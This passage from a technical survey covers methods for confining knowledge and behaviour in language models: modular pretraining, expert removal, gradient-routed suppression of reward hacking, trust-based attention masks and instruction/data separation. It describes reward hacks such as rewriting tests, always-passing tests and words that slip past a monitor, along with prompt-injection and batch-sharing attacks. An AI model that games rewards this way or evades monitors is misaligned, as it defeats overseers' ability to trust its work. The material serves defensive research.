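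GRAM did better than LoRA adapters when several modules were on at once. With all four on, its virology score was the same as with virology alone, although training had never used that combination. Adding up the outputs of four LoRA adapters lowered the scores in every category. People often have permission for more than one subject, and four modules that work together without interfering give 16 permission sets from one training run, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. But the comparison covered only one way of combining adapters. Averaging the adapters' predictions, as Tiwari and colleagues do, would keep them from interfering with one another inside the network.

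GRAM's combinations of modules also depend on more data than their switch settings indicate. The virology module trains beside a core that nuclear text has already changed, so a user with permission for virology alone gets answers that depend on nuclear text through both the core and the virology module.

The other advantage appeared when the researchers hid half the labels in a test on a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and the LoRA method treated unlabelled text as general text, so restricted documents without a label trained the base. GRAM ran unlabelled text through the core and all four modules and updated them all. With every module off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, and 0.96 on general text, against their 0.99. The likely cause is absorption, though the researchers have not confirmed it directly.

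The LoRA base is guaranteed to be exactly independent of every labelled document, but it learns the subject from the unlabelled ones. GRAM's core depends on both kinds, yet in the experiment it had less knowledge of the subject. As with SGTM, the better choice depends on how reliable the labels are. The size of GRAM's advantage in practice is uncertain, because the experiment hid labels at random. A real classifier tends to miss the documents least typical of its subject, and the modules may absorb those less well. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question for further research.

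### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM and the filtered base both require control over pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead start from a finished mixture-of-experts model and try to move hazardous knowledge into new experts that a developer can remove. In October 2026, they tested their method, REX, on Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, three open models with 26 to 35 billion weights or similar designs.

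In each layer, they find the eight experts with the largest difference between how often the router picks them for hazardous text and for general text. They add copies of these experts to the layer and scale the originals down to between 30 and 70 per cent, so that the router sends more of the hazardous text to the copies. Training then applies two masks. The gradient mask lets hazardous text update only the new experts and general text only the original ones, while both kinds update the router. The activation mask sets the new experts' scores to minus infinity for general text before the router selects experts, so the original experts must handle that text alone. Two extra terms in the loss push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text to the original ones.

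The masks control where new learning goes, but they can't undo what the model learned in pretraining. Hazardous text could then change every weight, including those in the attention layers, which REX now leaves frozen. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25 per cent, Qwen3.5 scored 83.2 per cent at the start and still scored 62.9 per cent after Jin and colleagues removed the new experts. They therefore applied RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, which lowered the score to 32.4 per cent.

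The new experts hold much of the knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned model, with no other change, raised the score to 80.8 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 hardly affected its score. It is less clear how much the gradient mask contributed. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, the settings kept the copied experts' weights fixed throughout, so they learned nothing new from hazardous text. The separation in those cases came from the copying, the scaling, the router and the training of the original experts on general text.

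The removal also erased some legitimate knowledge. Qwen3.5's score on biology and health subjects in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 86.9 to 66.9 per cent, while its score on other subjects fell from 81.7 to 79.0. REX can't provide any form of noninterference, because hazardous text influenced the surviving weights during pretraining and was used to train the router and guide the clean-up. Its results are evidence of how well the remaining model answers questions, which may be the best evidence available to a developer who can't repeat the pretraining.

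### What later training does to the partition

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions, usually changing all its weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* leaves open whether this would strengthen or weaken GRAM's separation. If a module is on during this training, its output affects every update to the core, and deleting the module afterwards doesn't remove that influence. A base trained on filtered data would also no longer be exactly independent of the data that was filtered out. If all the modules are off, they can't influence the core, but they may no longer fit it when a developer switches them back on.

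Jin and colleagues measured what happened to the removed knowledge when they tuned their models on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, excluding the life-science sets. The table shows the percentage of hazardous-biology questions the models answered correctly before and after tuning.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU clean-up alone | 41.6 → 78.8 | 33.3 → 81.0 | 48.5 → 71.5 |
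| Experts removed before tuning | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |
| Experts removed after tuning | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |

Much of the knowledge came back even though the tuning text was not meant to teach biology, so it must still have been in the surviving weights, where the clean-up had suppressed it. A filtered base has no such knowledge to recover, except what the filter missed. Keeping the new experts during the tuning and removing them afterwards worked best. Jin and colleagues explain that the router sends text related to the subject to those experts, so the updates that would revive the knowledge are mostly made there and are removed with them.

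For a filtered base, the developer can preserve the guarantee by reversing the order, tuning the base on unrestricted instructions first, then freezing it and training the adapters. When Morrison and colleagues trained a mathematics expert only on mathematical instructions, it scored 25.8 on their overall benchmark, below the 31.3 of the model they started from. Mixing in general instructions raised the score to 36.8, so each adapter would probably need general examples as well as restricted ones. Their design also requires them to retrain every expert whenever they upgrade the underlying model, and adapters fitted to a frozen base would likewise need retraining whenever the developer upgraded the base.

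The examples used for instruction tuning also need labels. Suppose a developer tunes the core on answers written by the complete model with its virology module on. Those answers depend on virology text, so under the join they carry the virology label, even if they never mention a virus. Training the core on them would bring the influence of restricted text back into the weights that every user shares.

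## Confining an unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. A reward function scores each attempt, or episode, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward function has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests its program has to pass.

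Developers can run a monitor that looks for hacks and lower the reward of every episode it flags. But hacks that the monitor misses still earn the full reward, so training can steer the model towards them. Gradient routing leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor's flags only to determine which weights a flagged episode may change.

### The diamond and the ghost

Cloud and colleagues tried this in 2024 with an agent on a five-by-five grid. One square held a diamond and another a ghost, and an episode ended when the agent reached either square or after 32 steps. The researchers wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but the training program could detect which square the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight. A random draw decided whether each square was under oversight. The agent could see the result, so it could learn to behave well only when it was under oversight.

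The network had one expert for each goal and a gate that mixed their outputs. Reaching either goal square earned the same reward. If the square reached was under oversight, the training program updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to select it. Otherwise it updated the whole network. After training, the researchers fixed the gate so that only the diamond expert ran.

With 5 per cent oversight, this agent did about as well as the alternatives with 30 per cent, and it had some success even at 1 per cent. Another agent, which was penalised for reaching the ghost under oversight, learned to avoid the ghost when overseen, but otherwise went to it whenever it was nearer than the diamond. Routing without a trained gate was not enough, because the experts began to specialise but the effect faded on average. Even the successful agent walked onto the ghost if it lay on the shortest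 path to the diamond.

### How GRAFT trains and removes a behaviour

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), freezes the original model and adds two small MLPs, a retain adapter and a forget adapter, beside the MLP in every block. In the largest reinforcement-learning experiment, each adapter had 28.3 million weights, about 0.35 per cent of the model's size.

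Each training step runs as follows:

1. With both adapters on, the model attempts each prompt several times, and the reward function scores the attempts.
2. The monitor flags the attempts in which it detects a hack. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the monitor was a simple rule.
3. The training program computes an advantage for each attempt, a measure of how its reward compares with those of other attempts at the same prompt.
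4. It updates the adapters according to the table below.

| Episodes | Adapters switched on | Adapters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| Flagged | Both | Forget only, with double the gradient |
| Anchor | Retain only | Retain only |

Anchor episodes train the model in the form the developer will deploy, ideally on tasks that it can't hack. After the last step, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

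The doubling compensates for updating only one adapter on a flagged episode. Without it, training would reinforce detected hacks less than undetected ones, which would indirectly make the monitor part of the reward.

The advantage also needs a correction. The usual formula subtracts the average reward of all attempts at the prompt, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose the model makes four attempts: an honest solution with reward 1, an honest failure with reward 0, and two flagged hacks with reward 1. The average is 0.75, so before division the honest attempts get 0.25 and −0.75, and training pushes the retain adapter away from the failure more strongly than toward the solution. GRAFT subtracts the average reward of the unflagged attempts only, so the honest attempts get 0.5 and −0.5.

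The researchers also tried LoRA adapters, which confined the behaviour less well. Two LoRA adapters correct the same weight matrix. If their corrections were unrestricted, each unflagged episode would produce the same gradient for both, so they would learn the same things from it. Separate MLPs have their own neurons, so they can learn different things.

### What the experiments found

The main experiment used Countdown-Code, a number puzzle. For example, given the numbers 44, 19 and 35 and the target 98, the model should answer 44 + 19 + 35. The model returns a solution file and a test file, and it gets full reward if its solution passes its own test. It can cheat by returning a test that always passes, by removing the check that the solution uses each number once, or by changing the problem. The monitor flagged every always-passing test and no other hack.

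The model was Qwen3-8B, which hacked on 4.7 per cent of attempts after preliminary fine-tuning. The researchers tested the deployed configuration by removing the forget adapter, then measuring the hack rate on prompts that allowed hacking and the solve rate on a version of the puzzle that did not. The model hacked on 1.6 per cent of attempts and solved 79.2 per cent of puzzles, up from 60.2 per cent before training. This gain is 19 points according to the figures in the paper's table, but about 16 according to its text. With the forget adapter in place, the model had used always-passing tests on up to 38 per cent of attempts.

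A reward penalty eliminated the always-passing tests, but the model then removed the number check on about 26 per cent of attempts. A developer who saw only the monitor's flags would have thought this model honest. Training both adapters on every episode and then deleting one left a hack rate of about 22 per cent, so deletion alone doesn't explain GRAFT's result. Two other methods induce hacking during training and then remove the prompt or vector that induced it. Inoculation prompting instructs or permits the model to hack, and preventative steering adds a vector associated with hacking to the model's internal state. Both left more hacking than GRAFT, and the resulting models solved fewer puzzles.

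The forget adapter had learned more than one way to hack. On LeetCode programming problems that allowed hacking, the complete model hacked on 39.6 per cent of attempts, against 11.5 per cent for the original model. It mostly did so by writing the expected test answers into its programs, which was not possible in the number puzzle. Removing the adapter lowered the rate to 9.9 per cent. In four other prompt formats, however, the complete model hacked about as often as the original, and removing the adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

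Six smaller environments used SmolLM2, a model with 135 million weights. In one, the model answered questions about objects and earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" when the question was about colour. The monitor did not detect "indeed", and a model trained with a reward penalty learned to use that word consistently. Across the six environments, almost all the hacks that remained under penalties and filtering were undetected. GRAFT led to the least hacking of all the methods and still improved on the original model's task performance. The monitor still affected the reward in these experiments, because a fifth of the episodes were anchor episodes with a penalty for flagged hacks. Without anchor episodes, task performance fell to nearly zero in two environments and below the original model's in a third.

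The researchers also adapted GRAFT to ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of recorded coding sessions. Half the sessions contained hacks, and they labelled a random fifth of those. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the resulting 32-billion-weight model never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30 per cent. GRAFT also did better than a method like that of *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which first trains an adapter on the unwanted behaviour, then freezes it while another adapter learns the task. Without the prompt to cheat, nearly every method had a hack rate below about 5 per cent, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run.

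GRAFT's advantage was smaller when some prompts did not allow hacking. In a version of Countdown-Code where hacking was impossible on half the prompts, all the methods solved about the same share of puzzles, and inoculation prompting also matched GRAFT on hacking. In the small environments, the researchers also used unhackable prompts as the anchor episodes. GRAFT's deployed model never hacked, even with 16 ordinary episodes for every anchor episode. But they consider this success less clear-cut, because the anchor episodes alone could account for the better task performance.

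### How a confined behaviour shapes later data

In reinforcement learning, unlike in training on a fixed document collection, what the model learns affects its later training data. A change to one flagged episode changes the forget adapter, which changes what the model does next. Soon the unflagged episodes change too, and the retain adapter learns from those.

This is an implicit flow. The mask stops flagged episodes from updating the retain weights, but the forget adapter helps determine which episodes those weights learn from. GRAFT has this flow even if the monitor makes no mistakes.

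The Countdown-Code runs made 16 attempts at each prompt. If the model used a detected hack in 90 per cent of attempts, about half the prompts would have at most one unflagged attempt. GRAFT would compare a lone unflagged attempt only with itself and give it an advantage of zero. The retain adapter would therefore learn nothing about the task from those prompts. At the 38 per cent that the runs reached, almost no prompts would have so few unflagged attempts.

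A sorting experiment shows the extreme case. The model could earn reward on some prompts by copying the list unsorted, and the researchers removed the instruction that had made the other prompts easy to recognise. The model then tried to copy the list on every prompt, so it produced no sorted lists for the retain adapter to learn from. A reward penalty did slightly better because it changed what the model tried.

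The same flow can also help. While a detected hack already earns full reward, the model has less to gain from finding an undetected one. In Countdown-Code, undetected kinds of hack never became more common than at the start. The researchers suggest this reduced incentive as one of three possible explanations for GRAFT's success, along with absorption and the smaller updates that result when the forget adapter already makes an undetected hack likely. The reduced incentive can't explain the fine-tuning result, where the data was fixed, or the small environments where the model kept producing undetected hacks. Generating all the episodes with the retain adapter alone would stop this flow but also remove the protection it provides.

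The paper mentions the feedback but does not measure it separately. One could measure it by training two pairs of models, where the models within each pair differ only in the reward for flagged hacks. In one pair, each model would generate its own episodes, while in the other, both would learn from the same recorded episodes. If the retain adapters differed more in the first pair, the extra difference would come from feedback.

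Flagged episodes also affect the retain adapter because they still count towards the standard deviation in the advantage. In the example with four attempts, if one of the flagged hacks had failed, the updates from the two honest attempts would be 13 per cent smaller. GRAFT also includes flagged episodes in the optimiser's running averages of the retain weights' squared gradients. A developer could remove both effects by leaving flagged episodes out of these calculations, but the feedback would remain.

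Even an honest episode might carry traces of the confined behaviour, because the forget adapter helped write it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes how a model can pick up another model's traits from its text if the two started from the same weights, even after filtering removes every visible sign of those traits. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal reports that training on a model's own answers can increase reward hacking even when every outcome has the correct label. Half the reasoning in that training data mentioned a test case, and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests. The effect may be weaker in GRAFT because it updates the same two-adapter model that wrote the episodes and learns from rewards rather than by imitation.

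Rewards can transmit hidden traits too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of numbers or invented syllables, which a judge with a favourite animal scored. The models never saw the judge's words, but in 17 of 48 set-ups their own preferences shifted slightly but measurably towards its animal. GRAFT's monitor doesn't change the rewards of ordinary episodes, but it selects which of them update the retain adapter. Nobody has tested whether that selection can transmit a trait.

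### When the monitor makes mistakes

GRAFT can remove undetected hacks only if the forget adapter's learning from detected hacks generalises to them. In an addition task with the same four extra words, the monitor originally caught "indeed" and missed the others. When the researchers swapped these, so that the monitor missed "indeed" and caught the others, the deployed model hacked about 60 per cent of the time. The same kind of swap made little difference in two other environments, probably because the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks.

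Random misses did less damage. Whether the monitor flagged all, a half, a quarter or a tenth of the detectable hacks, GRAFT's deployed model hacked less than one trained with a reward penalty, though it was often worse at the task. But as with GRAM's hidden labels, real mistakes are unlikely to be random. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its success during training, and that random errors do less harm than systematic ones.

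GRAFT's reinforcement-learning experiments did not use a language model as the monitor, although developers might well choose one. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that language-model monitors also miss hacks, often judging them harmless if the user in the transcript had accepted the result.

The experiments varied how many hacks the monitor missed, but not how often it flagged honest work. An honest solution flagged by mistake would train only the forget adapter, and the developer would later delete whatever the model had learned from it. If the monitor regularly flagged one kind of honest solution, the deployed model could be worse at problems that need that kind of solution.

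*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to confine hacking without a monitor. It initialises two LoRA adapters, one towards hacking and one away from it, and lets training sort the episodes between them. Deleting the hacking adapter reduced the hack rate from 52.9 to 19.5 per cent. But in a control run with the directions reversed, the rate after deletion was 22 per cent, so most of the reduction may have come from deleting half of the trained weights rather than from separating the behaviours.

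## Attention masks that block text of lower trust

Controlling a model's training data doesn't prevent an untrusted web page in a prompt from influencing the model's response to a trusted request. Preventing this requires the noninterference condition for prompts, M(p, f) = M(p, f′), where the web page is the forbidden part f. In a plain transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so a designer can enforce the condition by restricting which positions each position can attend to.

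### The rule and its proof

Give every position i a trust label Tᵢ, a number that is higher for more trusted text. A position may read only positions that are at least as trusted as itself. A mask enforces this by changing the attention scores before the layer turns them into shares:

> score of i for j = sᵢⱼ if Tⱼ ≥ Tᵢ, and −∞ if Tⱼ < Tᵢ

Since exp(−∞) is zero, a forbidden position gets no share and adds nothing to the total that the softmax divides by. In the earlier example, where a secret token shrank the shares of two public tokens, masking the secret token's score restores the public shares to one half each. If its share were instead deleted after the softmax, the public shares would stay at one third, so the secret token would still affect the result.

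Induction over layers proves that, if the lengths, order and labels of the texts are held fixed, the vector at position i in every layer depends only on tokens whose trust is at least Tᵢ.

At every layer, the vector at position i depends only on tokens with trust of at least Tᵢ. This holds before the first layer, because the vector at i comes from token i alone. Now suppose it holds for the vectors that enter some layer. Attention at i uses only the vectors at positions j with Tⱼ ≥ Tᵢ, both for the attention weights and for the values it averages. Each of those vectors depends only on tokens with trust of at least Tⱼ, which is at least Tᵢ. The MLP and normalisation steps work on each position separately, so they add no dependence on other tokens. The claim therefore holds for the vectors that leave the layer, and by induction for every layer. The model computes its next-token probabilities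 at i from the final vector at i, so they also depend only on tokens with trust of at least Tᵢ.

Two prompts that differ only in text less trusted than position i thus give exactly the same probabilities at that position. This holds for implicit flows as well as copied data, because the same rule applies to the shares and the values.

The induction relies on the mask being applied at every layer. If layer 10 of 32 used ordinary attention, tokens in a trusted request could attend to an untrusted page there. The masks in later layers would block further attention to the page, but the request's vectors would already contain information from the page, and other trusted positions could attend to those vectors.

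The proof also requires the order of labels to be transitive, which is guaranteed for numbers on a single scale but not for a hand-written list of permissions. Suppose a policy lets the user's request attend to a tool's result, and the tool's result attend to a web page, but does not let the request attend to the page. A single layer obeys this policy, but in the second layer the request attends to a tool result that already depends on the page. *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (Li and Guo, 2026) treats a mask as a table of permitted connections and shows that stacking layers only adds indirect connections, until the permitted flow is transitive.

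Language models already use a causal attention mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so later text can't affect how the model processes earlier text, whatever their labels. A trust mask therefore makes a difference only where less trusted text comes before more trusted text. If a prompt runs from the most trusted text to the least, and the answer has the lowest trust label, the trust mask blocks nothing beyond what causal attention already blocks.

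### Contextual Integrity Verification

*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) presents Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV), which adds a trust mask to trained models without retraining them. Its five labels, from most to least trusted, are system prompt, user, tool, document and web. A cryptographic signature ties each token to its label and position, so an attacker who can only supply text can't give that text a more trusted label. Each generated token gets the lowest trust level in the text before it.

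In the reported tests on Llama-3-8B, none of the 100 attack prompts in one collection or the 246 in another succeeded. Without a defence, 54 and 48 per cent succeeded, respectively. On ten kinds of harmless task, 93.1 per cent of the output tokens matched the original model's. The defence increased the average response time from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds.

Gupta proves by the same induction that less trusted text can't affect more trusted positions, as long as the mask blocks each position from attending to anything less trusted than itself. He states the result as a derivative of zero, which is weaker than independence, but his argument that no path connects the less trusted text to those positions also proves independence.

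The paper's mask does the reverse. It sets the score to −∞ when the reading position has lower trust than the position it would read, so positions in a web page can't read the system prompt, but positions in a user's request can read an earlier web page. This is probably not just a misprint, because the rule appears twice and an optional component that weakens updates at positions cut off from more trusted text relies on the same direction.

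The printed rule suits secrecy, where trusted text contains secrets that must not reach less trusted positions. Gupta lists this as a second goal alongside integrity. Enforcing both goals on the same scale would limit each position to reading text with its own label, so the model couldn't combine a system prompt with a user's question and would be of little use.

Neither direction explains the attack results. Suppose the system message comes first, the user's message second, and the answer has the user's label. The correct mask then blocks only what causal attention already blocks, so attacks should succeed about as often as on the undefended model. The printed mask stops the answer's tokens from attending to the system message. This would prevent the model from revealing the system message, but also from following it, and wouldn't by itself stop a jailbreak written entirely in the user's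 message.

The paper also reports replacing the model's "20 decoder layers", but Llama-3-8B has 32. If the other twelve kept ordinary attention, the theorem would not apply to the tested model, whichever way the mask worked. The zero attack rates therefore don't confirm the theorem. They were measured on 346 fixed prompts and are compatible with a true rate of nearly 1 per cent on similar prompts.

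### An exact mask that passes the test

*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) tested a simpler mask much more thoroughly. The mask hides one marked span of text from everything outside it, in every attention head of every layer. Tokens inside the span can still attend to the span itself and to the text before it. In effect, there are two labels, trusted and untrusted, and the answer is always labeled trusted.

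To check the mask, Russinovich replaced the hidden text with other text of the same length and compared all the models' internal values outside the span. They were identical to the last bit on all ten models, which ranged from 0.5 to 120 billion parameters. Russinovich also asked the models eight questions about facts stated only inside the span. They answered all eight correctly without the mask and none with it. The proof already covers every possible hidden text, so the tests only have to show that the software meets the proof's assumptions.

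Deleting the hidden text has the same effect and is simpler if one trusted program can do it, as Russinovich acknowledges. Masking is useful when people must still see the whole document, or when different requests may use different parts of it. A bank or law firm could keep one shared file and, for each request, mask the matters that the sender must not use.

### Why a protected answer cannot summarise the page

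Suppose a prompt contains a system message, then a web page, then the user's request to summarise the page. Someone has hidden a line in the page that tells the model to recommend a particular shop. The correct rule gives these permissions:

| Position | Trust | May read |
|---|---|---|
| System message | 3 | System message |
| Web page | 1 | System message, page |
| User's request | 2 | System message, request |
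| Answer with the page's label | 1 | Everything before it |
| Answer with the request's label | 2 | System message, request, its own earlier tokens |

The mask keeps the page from affecting how the model processes the request. Causal attention alone wouldn't do this, because the page comes before the request. But if the answer has low trust, it can attend directly to the page, including the hidden line, and the theorem doesn't protect it. Russinovich notes that CIV has this weakness, since the text it generates still attends to untrusted text.

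If the answer has the same trust label as the request, neither the hidden line nor the rest of the page can affect it. The model would give the same answer, or the same distribution over answers, for a page about beekeeping as for one about tax law. Adding more trust levels doesn't help, because each answer position either reads the page or doesn't. Noninterference itself causes the problem, since a summary has to change when the page changes.

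The mask can still protect part of an output. If the user asks the assistant to email a summary of the page to a colleague, the model could choose the recipient at trusted positions that can't read the page, then write the summary at untrusted ones. A program outside the model would have to label each part of the output in advance. If the untrusted text could determine when the trusted part resumes, the page could influence the trusted part through that timing. Systems that keep labels outside the model develop this division much further.

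Generated tokens also need correct labels when the model reads them back. Gupta's rule of taking the lowest trust is a join. If a chat program instead labelled all the assistant's earlier answers as trusted, a summary of the page would carry the page's influence into the next turn under a more trusted label. The marker that opens the assistant's turn also needs the answer's label, because the model predicts the answer's first word at that position.

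### Routes that the mask does not cover

The proof assumed that the length of the untrusted text was fixed. If the page in the example grows from 500 to 900 tokens, the request moves 400 positions further from the system message. Attention depends on token positions or distances, so the request's vectors can change even though it cannot attend to the page. Russinovich suggests padding hidden text to fixed lengths. With four possible lengths, such as 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the length would reveal at most two bits, and a single fixed length would reveal nothing.

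A tokeniser merges common sequences of letters, so it could combine the end of a trusted sentence and the start of the untrusted page into one token. The page might also contain the marker that ends the untrusted section, which would make the system treat the rest of the page as trusted. Russinovich's software checks that no token crosses the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and he advises developers to use random markers that an attacker can't guess. The system also needs to store cached results separately for each set of permissions, as Huang and Singh's does.

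Hybrid models replace part of their attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running state from each position to the next. The state after the page contains information about the page, and a mask can't block it because recurrent layers have no scores between pairs of positions. Russinovich runs these layers twice, so that text outside the hidden span uses a state computed as if the span's inputs were absent. This worked on all the hybrid models he tested. A model with several trust levels would need a separate state for each.

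A mixture of experts can break the proof's assumption that MLP layers treat each position separately. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert may process at a time, to spread work evenly across the hardware. Once an expert is full, further tokens skip it or go elsewhere, so how one token is processed depends on the others. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed that this lets one user's request change the answer to another user's request when a server processes them in the same batch.

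The researchers used Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer, and limited each expert to 38 tokens. The victim's prompt was "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", and the attacker controlled the other seven prompts in the batch. At first, one expert received 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's. After 60 rounds of random changes to the attacker's prompts, the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places, so the victim's token was dropped and the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

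The attack required control over the order of the batch and an unusually low capacity limit. Mixtral normally has no limit, and without one the attack fails. But tokens can also compete for an expert's capacity within a single prompt, where tokens from a web page could displace tokens from the user's request. Later tokens can even affect earlier ones, which causal attention would otherwise prevent. When each token uses two experts, the usual method assigns all first choices before any second choices, so a later token's first choice can fill the place that an earlier token would have taken as its second choice. Capacity limits remain in use for training, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes, so a developer who relies on a mask should check that the version serving users has no such limit.

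### Sharing a batch with other users

Quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory and time, can also let one request affect the results of another in the same batch. Dynamic quantisation sets the size of its rounding steps from the smallest and largest values present. If the values in a batch range from −1 to 1 and there are 255 steps, each step is about 0.008, and 0.1 rounds to 0.102. If another user's request adds a value of 10, the steps grow to about 0.043, and 0.1 rounds to 0.086.

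*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) finds this leak with a program that gives each user's input its own label and tracks the labels through a model's computation. The program stores only the lowest and highest labels that reached each number, since these are equal exactly when just one user's data could have influenced it. If every output has only its own user's label, the program has proved noninterference between users.

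The program proved 361 of 1,680 published model files free of leaks between users. It found leaks in 269, all due to dynamic quantisation, and was inconclusive for the rest. Each proof applies only to the input sizes checked. Küchler and colleagues think the quantisation leak may be hard to exploit, but it still violates noninterference in models that nobody had tampered with, and testing the models' answers would probably have missed it.

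Even without quantisation, computers round each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last few bits. As *CoRun* (2026) explains, a token's values can therefore depend on which requests share its batch, and the same prompt can produce different text even with a fixed random seed. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes the differences to how the system arranges each token's own sums, not to the values of other users' tokens. Another user's wording can't directly affect the output this way, though the number and length of their requests might. An exact comparison therefore needs software that gives the same result for any batch. On the 120-billion-weight model, Russinovich had to run every expert on every token to get identical bits, probably because the hidden text otherwise changed how the system grouped the tokens for each expert.

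### Training a model to separate instructions from data

Most assistants have to use untrusted text, so many researchers aim for the weaker property that the model may draw on a web page's contents but should not follow instructions in it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the model represents data. It splits each data token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (−x₂, x₁). Instruction tokens keep their usual vectors. The program that builds the prompt decides which text counts as data, so an attacker can't avoid the rotation by rewording the text.

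A model has to learn to use the rotation, so Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion weights on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, none of which contained attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with mostly similar performance on normal tasks.

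The next table shows how often instructions hidden in the data succeeded, averaged over the six models. BIPIA and StruQ are collections of such attacks.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attack after the data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attack before and after the data | 45% | 36% |

When the attacks came from the user rather than a document, their average success rate fell by about 9 points on two tests and did not change on a third, RuLES. Results varied widely between models. On the last StruQ test, the attack success rate fell from 45.3 to 7.6 per cent for Qwen3 but rose from 45.3 to 50.2 per cent for the smaller Llama 2.

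The rotation itself contributes to the effect. When Zverev and colleagues left the vectors for hidden instructions unrotated in an otherwise identical prompt, the model followed those instructions almost twice as often. But ASIDE doesn't block attention between positions, so every later position can still attend to the data, and only the model's learned behaviour keeps it from following instructions in the data.

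Such behaviour may not carry over to other uses. ASIDE's original tests covered only single exchanges. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, a newer model that can call tools. The modified model completed only 10 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of tool-using assistants, because it no longer produced usable tool calls. With five worked examples in the prompt, it scored 52.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, while the original model scored 68.3 per cent. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning all the weights on a narrow set of single exchanges caused the damage.

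Their own method is closer to a mask. For each attention head, it learns a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight given to untrusted text before the layer computes the shares of attention. If every number were 0, this would be a hard mask. The model can still work with the page because the numbers never reach 0 and training makes some heads pay more attention to untrusted text than before.

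This gave much better protection against attackers who adapted to the defence. A second model was trained to write attacks against GPT-OSS-20B and its defended versions. It succeeded up to 97 per cent of the time without a defence and at most 10 per cent with the learned gates. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro stayed at 67.2 per cent. An attacker with full access to the weights could still succeed 50 per cent of the time by using about three times as much computation. The paper concedes that no finite set of tests can establish security against attackers who adapt.

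*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) also adds a learned adjustment to attention based on each token's source. Its stated goal allows untrusted text to influence the output, as long as the output doesn't reflect any instruction in that text. This goal is more practical for an assistant than noninterference, but harder to define. For example, the sentence "customers must first call this number" in a refund policy both describes the policy and instructs the reader. Even a model that ignored every instruction in a page could pass on a false phone number when the user asks what the page says.

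## Training and testing a network to ignore a forbidden attribute

The forbidden input may also be a fact about a person, such as race, sex or age in a credit application. The simplest protection is to delete the attribute from the model's input. Two applicants who differ only in that attribute then always get the same decision, so the model satisfies noninterference exactly, whatever its size. A bank whose already trained network expects the attribute can get the same guarantee by entering the same value for every applicant.

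### A postcode that stands in for the attribute

Noninterference holds all other inputs fixed, and some of them may be correlated with the deleted attribute. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for credit. Half of each group has a high income, but most of group A lives in the north of the city and most of group B in the south. The model receives only income and postcode, and it approves everyone who has a high income or lives in the north.

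| | Group A | Group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, north | 40 | 10 | Approve |
| High income, south | 10 | 40 | Approve |
| Low income, north | 40 | 10 | Approve |
| Low income, south | 10 | 40 | Refuse |
| Total approved | 90 | 60 | |

The model approves 90 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B, although the groups have the same incomes. Among people with low incomes, the rates are 80 and 20 per cent. But changing an applicant's group while keeping income and postcode fixed never changes the decision. Taint tracking would detect the problem only if someone had labelled the postcode as restricted. Many other inputs are also correlated with race or sex, so labelling them all would soon restrict every decision.

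Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, define the problem as proxy use. A program uses a proxy if one of its intermediate results is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. Let X be the intermediate result and Z the attribute. The two measures are:

> association = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z)
>
> influence = probability that the output changes when X is replaced by its value for another, randomly chosen person

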